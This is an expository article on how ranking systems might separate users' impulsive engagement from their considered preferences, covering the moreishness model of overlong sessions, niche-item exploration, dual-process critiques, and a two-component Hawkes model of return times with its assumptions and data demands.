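# Separating Reflexive from Reflective User Preferences: Timing Signals, Direct Questions and Their Reliability in Ranking Systems

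## Two kinds of preference, and why time spent mixes them

Ranking systems order the items in the feeds of video apps, social networks and music services. They score each item a user might see, and they learn the scores from behaviour, chiefly what people click and how long they watch. But people also click and watch on impulse, in ways they would not endorse if they stopped to think, and behaviour logs record these impulses in the same way as considered wishes. Researchers have tried to identify the considered wishes from the timing of users' actions and by asking users directly. Both methods first require a definition of a considered wish, which is difficult to give.

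Suppose a user opens a short-video app at ten on a weekday evening, meaning to watch a few clips before bed. The early clips are good, and include a friend's holiday, a comedian she follows, and a trick for fixing a tap that she will use on Saturday. After that, each new clip starts before she has thought about whether she wants it. At a quarter to twelve she puts the phone down and wishes she had done so an hour earlier. The app's log for the evening lists about ninety videos, most of them played to the end, with two likes and a share, but it doesn't show when she had had enough.

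Her *reflexive preference* is what she favours when she chooses quickly and on impulse; papers in the field also call it System 1, temptation or "want". Her *reflective preference* is what she favours after consideration, also called System 2, enrichment, utility or "should". An *engagement signal* is a logged action such as a click, a like, a share or a second of watch time. In economics, a *revealed preference* is one inferred from choices, on the assumption that people choose what they want, and a *stated preference* is one the person reports when asked. Her revealed preference, inferred from the log, is for ninety videos, though if someone asked her at midnight she might state a preference for thirty.

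A ranking system uses such signals to predict what a user will do. A model estimates how likely she is to take each of several actions on each candidate video, based on her history and that of similar users. The system multiplies each probability by a weight set by the platform's engineers, adds up the products and sorts the videos by score. Suppose finishing a video counts 1 and sharing it counts 10. A video with a 60% chance of a finish and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.70, while one with 35% and 4% scores 0.75 and ranks higher. If the engineers halve the weight on shares, the order flips. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes most recommendation systems as relying on predicted engagement in this way, usually with clicks, likes, comments, dwell time and watch time as inputs. Whatever the user then does becomes training data, so the clips that held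 her at half past eleven raise the scores of similar clips tomorrow. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) claims that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast and affective responses, especially in high-volume settings, so the system learns too much from a person's reactive side.

### Four ways to define the considered wish

"On consideration" doesn't specify when the user does the considering, so working definitions vary. One uses what she chooses in advance, such as a time limit she sets on Sunday for the coming week. Another uses what she reports afterwards, in a rating or an answer about whether the time was well spent. A third uses what she keeps returning to over weeks, on the assumption that people decide less impulsively about opening an app than about leaving it. Models of return times build on this third definition, including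 the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. A fourth definition uses what she would endorse if she had time to think and knew the relevant facts. Some methods combine these definitions, such as models that use both ratings and choices to separate an item's appeal into enrichment and temptation.

The definitions probably agree that ninety videos were too many on the evening above, but they do not always agree. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2006), Keinan and Kivetz studied people who resist temptation and later wish they had not. They cite earlier work by Kivetz and Simonson, in which consumers who thought they were too prudent committed in advance to indulging. These consumers chose a luxury reward over cash of equal or greater value so that they could not spend the money on necessities, and some reversed the decision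 as its consequences drew near. Regret shifted the other way over time, from too much indulgence to too little. In one result, reported in Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), college students said they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break but had studied and worked too much during the previous year's.

These findings can all apply to one student. In October she pays for a week away with friends in December, because she knows she would otherwise stay at her desk. In January she says she wasted the week. A year later she says it was the best part of the year and that she should have gone for two. Her choice in advance and her later judgment are evidence that she prefers the trip, while her first judgment is evidence against it. Going again every winter would be further evidence for it, but could also be habit. Asking her to think it over doesn't settle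 the matter either. Keinan and Kivetz found that people who thought about the regret they would feel soon chose work and necessities, while people who thought about regret in the distant future chose leisure and luxury. The preference the student endorses therefore depends on whether she is asked to think about near or distant regret.

More data about her would not remove the disagreement, because she gave every answer sincerely. Anyone who measures reflective preference has to choose a standpoint and should state which one, because a feed trained on January surveys would offer her something different from one trained on October bookings.

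### A session that outlasts the wish for it

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take the standpoint of the long-run self and ask what a platform can learn about that self from behaviour. They start with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties it without much thought, and the host takes the empty bowl as a sign of pleasure and refills it. The host means well, as does the platform in their model, which aims only at its users' welfare. The platform goes wrong because it observes what users consume but not what they get out of it.

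In the model, a user sees items one after another, and each item she still wants has an average *value* v to her reflective side. While watching, she gives up whatever else she could be doing, and the value of that per item is the *outside option* W. A wanted item therefore gives her a net benefit of v − W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and every later item she watches brings her a net loss of W. The probability q is called the *span* of the content because a higher q means the content keeps her interest longer.

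If this were all, the host would be right. The user would leave as soon as she had had enough, so a longer session would come from a longer span and mean a happier user.

Each item also has some probability p of appealing to System 1, the impulsive side. When it does, the user takes the next item automatically, because System 1 responds faster than System 2. System 2 decides whether to leave only when an item fails to appeal to System 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content, after the guest's wish for one more chip. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. It weighs the whole expected session, including the part it won't control, and stays away if the total is negative.

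A session thus falls into a wanted stretch and a surplus stretch. The wanted stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W. The surplus stretch lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing W, and its length is zero if the last wanted item happens not to appeal to System 1. Adding the two gives the expected session length E[T] and the expected utility E[S]:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

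E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both hold only while the second expression is positive. When it is negative, the user does not visit, so length and utility are zero.

Suppose one feed shows science videos and another shows celebrity gossip. A wanted video is worth 4 in either feed, and the outside option is worth 1. The science feed has the longer span, and the gossip feed is more moreish.

| | Span q | Moreishness p | Wanted videos | Surplus videos | Session length | Utility |
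|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 × 5 − 1 = 14 |
| Gossip feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 |

Users of each feed watch six videos on average, but one feed gives them seven times as much value as the other. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the outcomes, would find no difference between the feeds if it compared session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the platform cannot solve this problem by measuring session length more carefully. Different mixtures of span and moreishness can produce the same session length, and the platform cannot tell them apart from users' behaviour within the session unless it knows more about its content.

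The model also accounts for a pattern that puzzles product teams, in which the heaviest users are the ones who delete the app. Suppose a platform starts with the science feed and makes it steadily more moreish, leaving span and value unchanged. Sessions lengthen from 6 videos towards 20. At 20, which corresponds to a moreishness of 15/16, the loss from the videos the user didn't want cancels the gain from the ones they did, and utility is zero. If the feed becomes even slightly more moreish, the user stops coming and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that along any path of this kind, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of zero.

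### When maximising engagement does harm

Some moreishness can benefit users, because gripping content is often enjoyable and a platform may be unable to change one property without changing the other. Suppose the value of a video is 3.6 + 0.8p, where p is its moreishness, and span is still 0.8. The user's utility is 13 when p is zero and rises to a maximum of 14 at p = 0.5, so up to that point a platform that pursued longer sessions also made her better off. Beyond it, utility falls while sessions continue to lengthen. Engagement peaks at a p of about 0.94, where she watches nearly 22 videos and her utility is zero. A team that saw only session lengths could not tell that it had passed the best point for the user.

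Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of value, span and moreishness that a platform can offer its *content manifold*, and they prove two general results about it. The first is that whenever the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, and is strictly worse for the user, it must either be more moreish, or have both a longer span and a lower value. Higher moreishness is the familiar complaint about feeds that hook people. A longer span with a lower value requires no impulse. For example, a viewer who wants to fix a tap sits through six instructional videos where a short one would have done, and System 2 agrees to every one of them.

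The other result gives conditions under which engagement is a safe target. If no content on offer is very moreish, and all of it has nearly the same value, then maximising engagement reduces the user's utility only slightly. The loss is at most 2b times the session length that is best for the user, plus a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a), where a is the highest moreishness on offer and all values lie within b of some central value v₀. With moreishness never above 0.1, values within 0.1 of 4, and a best session of six videos, the loss is less than 1.7 out of a utility of about 18. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host may refill without asking. The platform does not observe moreishness or value, though, so a designer would have to estimate both before using the theorem to judge whether a particular feed is safe.

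In the model, a platform can tell the two feeds apart with a little outside information. Suppose it asks a sample of users after each session how worthwhile the session was, and their answers track utility. In the science feed, longer sessions would go with higher utility at every length. In the gossip feed, utility would rise at first, peak at three or four videos and then fall. A ten-video gossip session contains on average fewer than three wanted videos and gives the user a utility of about 0.3, compared with nearly 24 for ten science videos. The platform can also learn from design changes such as suggested breaks. A break hardly affects someone who wants to go on, but it gives System 2 a chance to leave if only System 1 was keeping her there, so a burst of departures straight after breaks is evidence of moreish content. Visitor numbers also help, because they distinguish a change that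 lengthens sessions but drives visitors away from one that increases both.

The model rests on strong simplifying assumptions. Items are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the user does not change either, so the model leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge may play a major part in overconsumption. Another assumption, more important for any method that relies on return visits, is that the user accurately predicts what a visit will be worth to her. The model therefore excludes someone who underestimates every evening how long she will stay, and who could keep visiting for years even though the visits leave her worse off.

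*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assigns the two systems somewhat different roles. System 2 decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and System 1 decides for how long. For example, a person who wants calm music at work picks a first track and autoplay supplies the rest. Her engagement is measured by the number of tracks that play before she intervenes. If the music that holds her longest is not the music that serves her best, and she always accepts what comes, the algorithm gains no engagement by offering anything else. She can steer it only by refusing the more gripping music often enough that offering it no longer yields the most engagement. The user can therefore correct the algorithm's picture of her, but she has to do the work herself.

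### Divergence without impulse

Engagement and utility can diverge even if users never act on impulse. Besbes and colleagues show this with a user who always picks the best option available to her. On each visit the system shows her two items, and she takes whichever she values more or goes elsewhere. Each item is either popular or niche. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone. Niche items are very valuable to a small share of users and slightly worse than nothing for the rest, so their average value across all users is zero. The system must infer which kind of user she is from her choices alone.

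When enthusiasts for the niche type are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement is to show only popular items, because engagement counts each choice once, however much the user values the item. With the popular type's appeal set at 1, a user who sees two popular items picks one of them on about 84% of visits. A perfectly chosen niche item could raise that to at most 100% for an enthusiast, although the utility she gets from it has no upper limit.

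Besbes and colleagues compare this with an exploring policy that shows one popular and one niche item at first, keeps a running estimate of whether the user is an enthusiast, and switches to two popular items once the evidence suggests otherwise. For a patient platform, one that discounts each future visit by only 1%, the exploring policy gives up 0.12% of engagement and raises average utility by 53.4%. A platform that values only the present visit gives up 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility.

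The 53% comes from a limiting case in which the share of enthusiasts approaches zero while their enjoyment grows in proportion. In that limit, the entire average gain goes to them, and everyone else does slightly worse because for a while one of their two slots holds something they do not want. The figure will be less impressive to readers who think an immense benefit to very few people cannot simply be added to small losses for very many. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme distributions of taste, with a platform that knew nothing about those distributions beforehand, and found that the two objectives conflicted when strong niche tastes were rare. Doubts about the figure do not affect the mechanism, which involves no weakness of will. A method that removed every trace of impulse from the data would therefore still miss enthusiasts who had never been shown the right item.

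### Objections to the division

The labels System 1 and System 2 come from dual-process psychology, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow, effortful kind. Psychologists disagree about whether this division is sound. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that nobody has shown that the features used to tell the two kinds apart occur together in two bundles. They see good reason to think that whether a process is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable can vary independently, and they want psychologists to abandon the typology. Pennycook and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this argument by saying that a dual-process theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a feature that correlates with nothing else predicts nothing. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the distinction for reasoning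 and decision making, concede that many of the criticisms apply to some of its applications.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments that bear more directly on ranking systems. In one design, people solve the same problem twice. For example, they work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. They first answer immediately, under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, and then answer again with as much time as they like. People who end with the right answer, five cents, typically gave it the first time too, whereas the traditional account predicts that they would start with the tempting ten cents and correct themselves. In one large study that De Neys cites, preventing people from deliberating lowered their accuracy on a range of such problems from 62% to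 52%, so people can do much of this supposedly deliberate thinking without deliberating.

 

These criticisms do not seriously damage the model of the overlong session, because it does not rely on the psychology behind the labels. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the names for their vividness and take the formal machinery from the economics of time inconsistency, in which a person's plans and later choices conflict. Their model requires only that System 1 carry the user on to the next item unless something interrupts it. The formulas are the same whether or not System 1 is also unconscious or error-prone. The criticisms are a bigger problem for anyone who reads a quick click as impulsive and a slow one as considered, since a fast response may well express a wish that the person would endorse after an hour's thought. However, De Neys's evidence comes from puzzles, moral dilemmas and decisions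 about sharing money, and it is unclear how far it applies to scrolling and tapping on a screen.

Another objection accepts the division but questions whether reflective preferences should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective that System 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. This is reasonable for the user who wishes she had gone to bed. But reflective judgments can be wrong for reasons of their own, most likely guilt.

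Keinan and Kivetz explain the reversal in their students by arguing that guilt about an indulgence fades, while the sense of having missed out persists and often grows. In one test, they asked 124 university students who felt more regret, a person who had eaten chocolate cake or one who had eaten fruit salad, a day, a year or five years before. In another, described in Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, participants imagined having chosen the cake and mentioned guilt more often when they imagined the next day than ten years later. Judgements about strangers and imagined desserts are weak evidence for how people feel about their own evenings, although the research also covered real past choices between work and pleasure. Part of the explanation for later regret is that some chances to enjoy life are unique, and a feed of short videos offers few of those. The fading of guilt therefore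 seems more likely to apply to feeds than the growing sense of loss.

For *The guilty couch potato*, Reinecke, Hartmann and Eden surveyed 471 people online about their television viewing and video gaming the previous day. According to Mainz University's *Using media as a stress reducer after a tough day at work*, those who had felt most worn out after work or school were more inclined to regard their viewing or playing as procrastination. They felt guilty about it, and the guiltier they felt, the less they recovered. So the people who perhaps had the most reason to rest judged their rest most harshly. The British Psychological Society points out that this was not an experiment and that causation may run the other way. If an evening of television fails to restore someone, she may come to think it was a waste and then feel guilty.

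A low survey rating means different things under the two readings. If poor rest causes the guilt, the rating is a fair report on the programme. If guilt spoils the rest, the rating is still a fair report on the evening, but the problem is the viewer's belief about watching television. A ranking system trained on her answer would stop recommending the programme without changing that belief.

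## Estimating lasting value from the times at which users return

When watch time and ratings are unreliable, a platform can still use the times at which a user opens the app. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, System 1 can keep her in a session but only System 2 starts one, so the times of her visits should reveal more about her reflective preference than what she does during them. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds a statistical method on this idea, with one large correction. Because people also open apps on impulse, a visit by itself proves little, so the method relies on how long each session goes on affecting later visits. It assumes that a moreish session draws the user back soon or not at all, whereas a worthwhile one slightly raises her chance of returning, and this effect lasts a long time.

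Suppose the woman with the short-video app watches celebrity gossip one Monday evening, reopens the app three times before midnight, and then leaves it alone until Friday. The next Monday she watches science videos, puts the phone away, and comes back on Tuesday and Thursday. The gossip was followed by four return visits and the science by only two, but the spacing of the visits suggests that the science had more lasting value. Two weeks are hardly evidence, because she may have been bored on the first Monday and busy on the second, but a regular difference of this kind over very many sessions would be.

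Researchers were predicting return times well before this, mostly for commercial reasons. *Time-Sensitive Recommendation From Recurrent User Activities* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2015) predicted both what a user would want at a given moment and when she would next come back. *Neural Survival Recommender* (Jing and Smola, 2017) modelled return times with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past sessions forward to the next one. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (Grob, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar network to data from a large online shop and also accounted for users who had not returned by the time the records ended. The return time of such a user is unknown. Leaving her out makes the average absence look too short, and so does counting only the time that has passed so far. Grob and colleagues instead used a method from survival analysis, the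 statistics of how long it takes for something to happen. For such a user, they fit the model to the probability that she stays away at least as long as she already has.

A shop can use these predictions to offer a customer a discount before she stops returning, and for that purpose her reasons for returning hardly matter. Agarwal and colleagues regard Jing and Smola's model as the closest to their own, but say the main difference is that Jing and Smola assume all of a user's choices accord with her utility. A ranking system built on that assumption would count the gossip evening as four successes.

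### Event rates and the Hawkes process

These models describe a user by an *event rate*, or *intensity*, λ(t), which is the expected number of visits per unit of time at time t, given everything that has happened before. At a rate of 0.3 visits a day, the chance of a visit in the next hour is a little over 1%. The simplest case is the Poisson process, in which the rate never changes, so a visit five minutes ago does not affect when the next one comes.

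In a *Hawkes process* each event raises the rate for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, and Santos, Lemmerich and Helic (2021), in *Surfacing Estimation Uncertainty in the Decay Parameters of Hawkes Processes*, mention uses in finance and in the study of online communities. With the usual exponential decay, the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ e^(−β(t − t′))

where the sum runs over the times t′ of all past events. The *base rate* μ covers visits that no earlier visit prompted. The *infectivity* α is the number of further visits that one visit triggers directly, on average, and the *decay rate* β sets how quickly its influence fades. Because β also multiplies the exponential, changing it leaves the number of triggered visits alone and only moves them closer together or further apart.

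Triggered visits can trigger more visits. If α is 0.5, each spontaneous visit leads on average to half a visit, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of two visits including the first. The long-run rate is μ/(1 − α). The infectivity α has to stay below 1, because otherwise each visit would trigger at least one more on average and the rate would keep growing.

### Two effects of one session

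Agarwal and colleagues give every session two effects on the rate of later visits, one for each system:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The first term in the brackets represents System 1 and the second represents System 2. The strengths α₁ and α₂ vary between sessions, depending on what the user watched. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ are specific to each user, and β₁ must be larger than β₂ so that the effect of moreishness always fades faster than the effect of utility.

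In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set the base rate to 0.3 and the decay rates to 4 and 1. They give no unit of time, so we will assume days for now. A session with a System 1 strength of 0.4 and a System 2 strength of 0.1 then adds 1.6 e^(−4t) + 0.1 e^(−t) to the rate.

| Time since the session | System 1 term | System 2 term | Rate including the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.600 | 0.100 | 2.000 |
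| 12 hours | 0.217 | 0.061 | 0.577 |
| 1 day | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.366 |
| 2 days | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.314 |
| 3 days | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.305 |

The two terms are equal at t = ln(16)/3, or about 0.92 days. Before then, most of the visits the session triggers are impulsive, and afterward most come from its utility. But by then each term has fallen to 0.04, compared with a base rate of 0.3, so the part of the curve that is informative about utility rises only slightly above the rate of visits that would have happened anyway.

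Agarwal and colleagues calculate the two strengths by comparing the session with the user. Engineers describe each item by a list of numbers, its *vector*, and similar items have similar vectors. A session's vector is the average of its items' vectors. Each user has two vectors, u₁ for what she finds moreish and u₂ for what has utility for her. They multiply the session's vector by one of the user's vectors, entry by entry, and add up the products to get a score x between −1 and 1. The corresponding strength is (x + 1)/4. Each strength therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

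For example, suppose a feed contains science videos and gossip videos. The first number in each vector stands for science and the second for gossip, so a science video is (1, 0) and a gossip video is (0, 1). Suppose the user's moreishness vector is (−0.4, 0.8) and her utility vector is (0.6, −0.4).

| Feed | System 1 strength | System 2 strength | Visits each session triggers | Long-run visits per day |
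|---|---|---|---|---|
| All science | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All gossip | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The gossip feed brings her back an eighth more often. A platform that counted visits would choose it, and so would one that ranked videos by the sum of her two vectors, (0.2, 0.4), but ranking by the utility vector alone puts science first. Even if the model's assumptions all hold, then, frequent return does not prove utility. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily active users by making sessions so engaging that System 1 keeps bringing people back.

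They also consider the more respectable aim of maximising a user's utility over a long period rather than in one session. Some moreishness can help here. Suppose two feeds have the same base rate. A feed with a System 2 strength of 0.48 and a System 1 strength of 0.05 brings the user back 0.64 times a day and yields 0.31 units of utility a day. A feed with both strengths at 0.42 gives her less utility per visit but brings her back 1.88 times a day, yielding 0.79 units a day. By this measure, the platform should make its useful content more gripping. But the measure counts only what she gains from each visit and omits the outside option, so a feed that tripled her visits by appealing to impulse could easily leave her worse off.

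A session in the model can raise the rate of later visits or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because a session's strength is never negative. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), the rate at which a user engages rises when her utility from an item exceeds a threshold and falls when it does not, so a run of poor recommendations drives her away altogether. That paper also lets her interest decline during long use, which Agarwal and colleagues leave out. In their model, a user who stayed away for two weeks because of a miserable session would look like someone whose session had no effect and whose base rate happened to produce a long gap.

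### Why the two effects can be separated

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* when only one set of parameter values could have produced the distribution of the data. A model based on session length alone is not identifiable, as the example of the science and gossip feeds in the previous section showed. Agarwal and colleagues prove that their model of return times is identifiable if the two decay rates are positive and unequal and three assumptions hold.

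They first assume that each strength is a linear function of the session's vector, apart from a known adjustment to the vector's length. The formula (x + 1)/4 meets this condition. They expect the result to hold for any one-to-one formula but do not prove it.

Their second assumption is that what the platform shows a user at a given time may depend on her tastes and on chance, but not on when she made her earlier visits. Agarwal and colleagues call this assumption crucial, and it is the hardest to meet.

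The third assumption is that the sessions vary enough over time to cover every dimension of the vectors, since a user who had only seen science could reveal nothing about her taste for gossip. There must also be at least one stretch of time during which she would see the same items whenever she arrived, as happens when someone logs in twice before the feed refreshes.

The proof is easiest to follow with the content of the session held fixed. The extra rate after the session is the sum of two exponential curves. After a long enough gap, the faster-decaying curve is close to zero, and what remains decays at the rate β₂ from a starting height that gives α₂. Subtracting that curve from the total leaves the fast one, which gives β₁ and α₁. Agarwal and colleagues reach the same conclusion by rescaling the total into a probability distribution, a mixture of two exponential distributions, and citing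 Henry Teicher's 1961 theorem that only one such mixture can produce a given distribution. If the decay rates are equal, the two curves merge into one with strength α₁ + α₂, and no amount of data can separate α₁ from α₂.

Each kind of session then supplies one equation for each of the user's vectors. In the example, a science session with a System 2 strength of 0.40 gives 0.6 as the first entry of u₂, and a gossip session with a strength of 0.15 gives −0.4 as the second. Ten dimensions require ten sufficiently different kinds of session, which Agarwal and colleagues note is the same requirement as in linear regression. Their written proof doesn't quite match the model, because it lets a session's content change with the same time variable that measures the decay. In the model, the content belongs to a past session and stays fixed while its effect fades. The argument works once the proof treats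 the content this way.

Another theorem shows that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows. Neither theorem gives the number of sessions a platform would need in practice.

### Fitting the model to simulated users

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed visits most probable. For a record that runs from time 0 to time T, the likelihood is the product of the rates at the moments when visits occurred, multiplied by e^(−N), where N is the total number of visits expected under the model over that period. The likelihood is higher when the parameters give high rates at times with visits and low rates at times without them. It also includes the time between the last visit and T, so it accounts for users who have not yet come back.

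A single return is weak evidence of which system caused it. For example, suppose a moreish session has a System 1 strength of 0.4 and a System 2 strength of 0.1, while a useful session has the reverse, with the same base and decay rates. A next visit after about two and a half hours is about 1.5 times as likely following the moreish session, and one after exactly a day is about 1.4 times as likely following the useful session. Even these ratios assume that the analyst already knows the base rate and both decay rates, which in practice the analyst has to estimate from the same data.

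Agarwal and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data that they generated from their own model with known parameters. They simulated one user at a time, since the model treats users as independent, with a catalogue of 1,000 items and ten-dimensional vectors. Each session contained one to six items drawn at random from the catalogue. They split the record into samples of 1,000 sessions because the computation needed for the likelihood grows with the square of the number of sessions. In the first experiment, the user's two vectors were at right angles, so her impulses and her considered wishes were unrelated. The error in all the estimates fell as the number of samples rose from about 100 to 1,100.

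They then varied the gap between the decay rates, with 1,024 samples for each setting. When the rates were equal, the errors in the two user vectors were very high, although the procedure still recovered the base rate and the decay rates reasonably well. The errors dropped sharply as the gap widened and levelled off at decay rates of 4 and 1. This agrees with the theorem and also shows that, in practice, a small gap is nearly as bad as none.

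The other experiments compared ranking items by the estimated utility vector with ranking them by the sum of both vectors, which stood in for a system that optimises engagement. The model does not describe how clicks or watch time arise, so the sum is an assumption, which Agarwal and colleagues made in the spirit of Kleinberg's model. They measured the utility of the top ten items on the scale of the System 2 strength, where the maximum is 0.5.

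Ranking by the utility vector reached 0.5 throughout. Ranking by the sum did well when the two vectors pointed in similar directions, but lost nearly half the utility as soon as they conflicted even slightly. Much of that sudden loss comes from the artificial catalogue, whose items fall into ten tight clusters. One cluster matches the user's utility vector exactly, and another matches most of what she finds moreish. Once the vectors begin to conflict, the moreish cluster overtakes the useful one in the combined ranking and fills the top ten. The decline would probably have been more gradual if the catalogue had included items spread between the clusters. The scale also affects how large the loss looks, because an item unrelated to the user's utility vector scores 0.25, and only an item directly opposed to it scores zero.

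In the last experiment, Agarwal and colleagues varied the share of items that matched the user's utility vector and made the rest match her moreishness vector. The utility of the combined ranking was very low when useful items were scarce and rose with their share. This was almost inevitable, because an item that copies either vector gets the same score on the sum of the two. The combined ranking therefore could not separate useful items from moreish ones, and its top ten roughly matched the mix in the catalogue. Ranking by utility again reached the maximum, since even a 10% share of 1,000 items leaves 100 useful ones to fill ten places.

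These experiments show that the procedure finds the right answer when its assumptions hold and it has a lot of data. The large advantage over engagement then follows almost automatically, because Agarwal and colleagues define utility by the same vector that one of the two rankings uses.

### What the slow component measures

The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one, but it does not establish that the slow effect is utility. Agarwal and colleagues build that assumption into the model by requiring β₁ to exceed β₂. They argue that people may get bored if only impulse drives their use, whereas useful sessions keep bringing them back.

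Return times can mislead the model in both directions. A user fixing a tap might open the app five times in forty minutes to check a repair clip. She would endorse these visits on reflection, but because they form a short burst, the model attributes them to the clip's moreishness. She might also get into a quarrel in the comments under a video and keep going back for ten days to see who has replied, wishing each time that she had never joined in. The influence of that session fades slowly, so the model counts it as utility.

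Habit is the best-known case of slow influence without value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a user's visits may have little to do with her experience on the platform. The method would work best where impulses are brief and good content has no natural end. On a platform for quick practical answers, it may well mistake each of the two components for the other.

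Other attempts to separate the systems need a comparable assumption. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) uses how often a person picks each option from different menus, without any timing data. With some fixed probability, System 2 is active and picks the best option. Otherwise System 1 picks at random, favouring options with more intuitive appeal. The analyst can recover the two parts from the frequencies of choice, but only by taking consistency as the sign of deliberation. Someone who always chooses chocolate cake and always regrets it would therefore be classed as deliberating. In both models, the mathematics can divide behaviour into two patterns, but outside evidence, such as users' own judgements, is needed to show which pattern is System 2.

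The item vectors may also fail to separate useful items from empty ones. Agarwal and colleagues treat these vectors as known and suggest that a platform could build them from item attributes, sound and images, or engagement signals. If it uses engagement signals, a useful video and an empty one that attract the same clicks from the same people will have nearly the same vector. No user vector could then rank the useful video clearly above the empty one, however much the platform learned about the user from her return times.

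### Feeds that respond to the user

Personalised feeds do not satisfy the assumption about arrival times. A platform that retrains its model every night on the day's logs shows frequent visitors different things from rare ones. Many apps also try to win back users who have been away, and may show them the most gripping content when they return. Merkov and Rohde (2025), in *A Point Process Model for Optimizing Repeated Personalized Action Delivery to Users*, formalise this more general situation, using advertising as their example. The system observes a user, acts, observes the user again and uses what it has learnt to choose the next action. They address how to estimate the effects of such actions, but do not divide each user into two systems.

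If a feed reacts to users' past arrivals, the estimates may still be right, but they are no longer guaranteed to be, and some of the likely errors are predictable. Suppose a platform shows gossip to people who return after a long absence, and these people tend to visit a few times and then leave again. The method will estimate that gossip has a short-lived effect, though the short run of visits may have more to do with the kind of person who had stayed away.

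Users cause the same difficulty by choosing what to watch. A bored commuter opens the app every ten minutes and picks gossip, both because of her boredom. At weekends, when she has time, she opens it once a day and picks documentaries. Her gossip sessions come in bursts, and because the model has no data on her boredom, it attributes the bursts to the gossip. This could not happen in the simulations, because the items were drawn at random. A platform could imitate that arrangement by randomising a small part of the feed for some users, though they would get worse recommendations for a time.

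Assuming a constant base rate can also produce false effects. Someone who uses the app at random moments, but only between eight and midnight, produces clusters of visits separated by long gaps. A model with a constant base rate will fit these clusters as self-excitation, even if no session influenced another. Grob and colleagues mention weekly, monthly and yearly cycles in web use, as well as paydays and festivals. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a base rate that varies with time, a fairly standard extension. They admit that changes in the platform's recommendations or the user's tastes could also distort the method's results.

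### How much data it would take

The experiment with different decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for one simulated user. A real person who had ten sessions a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Even 100 samples, near the lower end of the range in the first experiment, would take 27 years.

The simulation's unit of time is not stated, which makes the comparison worse. With that simulation's parameters and items drawn at random, the user visits about twice every three units. If she visits ten times a day, a unit is roughly an hour and a half, and the supposedly lasting effect of utility falls by half in little more than an hour. If a unit is a day, the record would cover about 4,200 years.

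On a real app, an effect would presumably have to run for weeks to count as lasting. If each session's effect had a half-life of one week and a user visited ten times a day, the effects of about a hundred sessions would overlap at any moment. The platform would have to work out how much each session had contributed to a total that hardly changes from day to day. In the simulation, less than one further session falls within the typical lifetime of a slow effect. The experiments therefore do not test the case that matters most for telling considered wishes from impulses.

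To address the shortage of data, Agarwal and colleagues suggest merging the records of many users who seem to behave alike into one "super user". The platform estimates a joint pair of vectors for this super user, then adjusts them for each individual. A thousand similar people who each open the app ten times a day would produce a million sessions in about a hundred days, and a large platform has many groups of that size.

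To pool similar users, the platform would have to know who is similar before it had estimated the vectors. Grouping people by their clicks would bring together those with the same mixture of impulse and considered wish, which the method is supposed to separate. Pooling can also create the pattern it is meant to detect. Suppose half the group return within hours or not at all, whatever they have watched, while the other half return over several days. Each person has a single decay rate, but in the merged record the extra visits after a session follow the sum of a fast curve and a slow one. The procedure will therefore fit both an impulsive and a reflective component to the merged record, even though no individual has both.

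Decay rates are difficult to estimate even without these complications. Santos and colleagues simulated a Hawkes process with a single decay rate of 1.2 and calculated how well other values fitted the same data. A wide range of rates around the true value fitted about equally well, and the best fit was not always the true rate. Results also varied more when there were few observations or when the process changed partway through. They recommend reporting the range of plausible decay rates instead of a single best value. This is more important here because the model has two decay rates, and errors in them carry over into the user's vectors. *Non-parametric kernel estimation for symmetric Hawkes processes* (2011) closely recovered an exponential curve from 130,000 simulated events without assuming its shape, but that curve had only one component and its height did not depend on a vector of ten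 unknown numbers.

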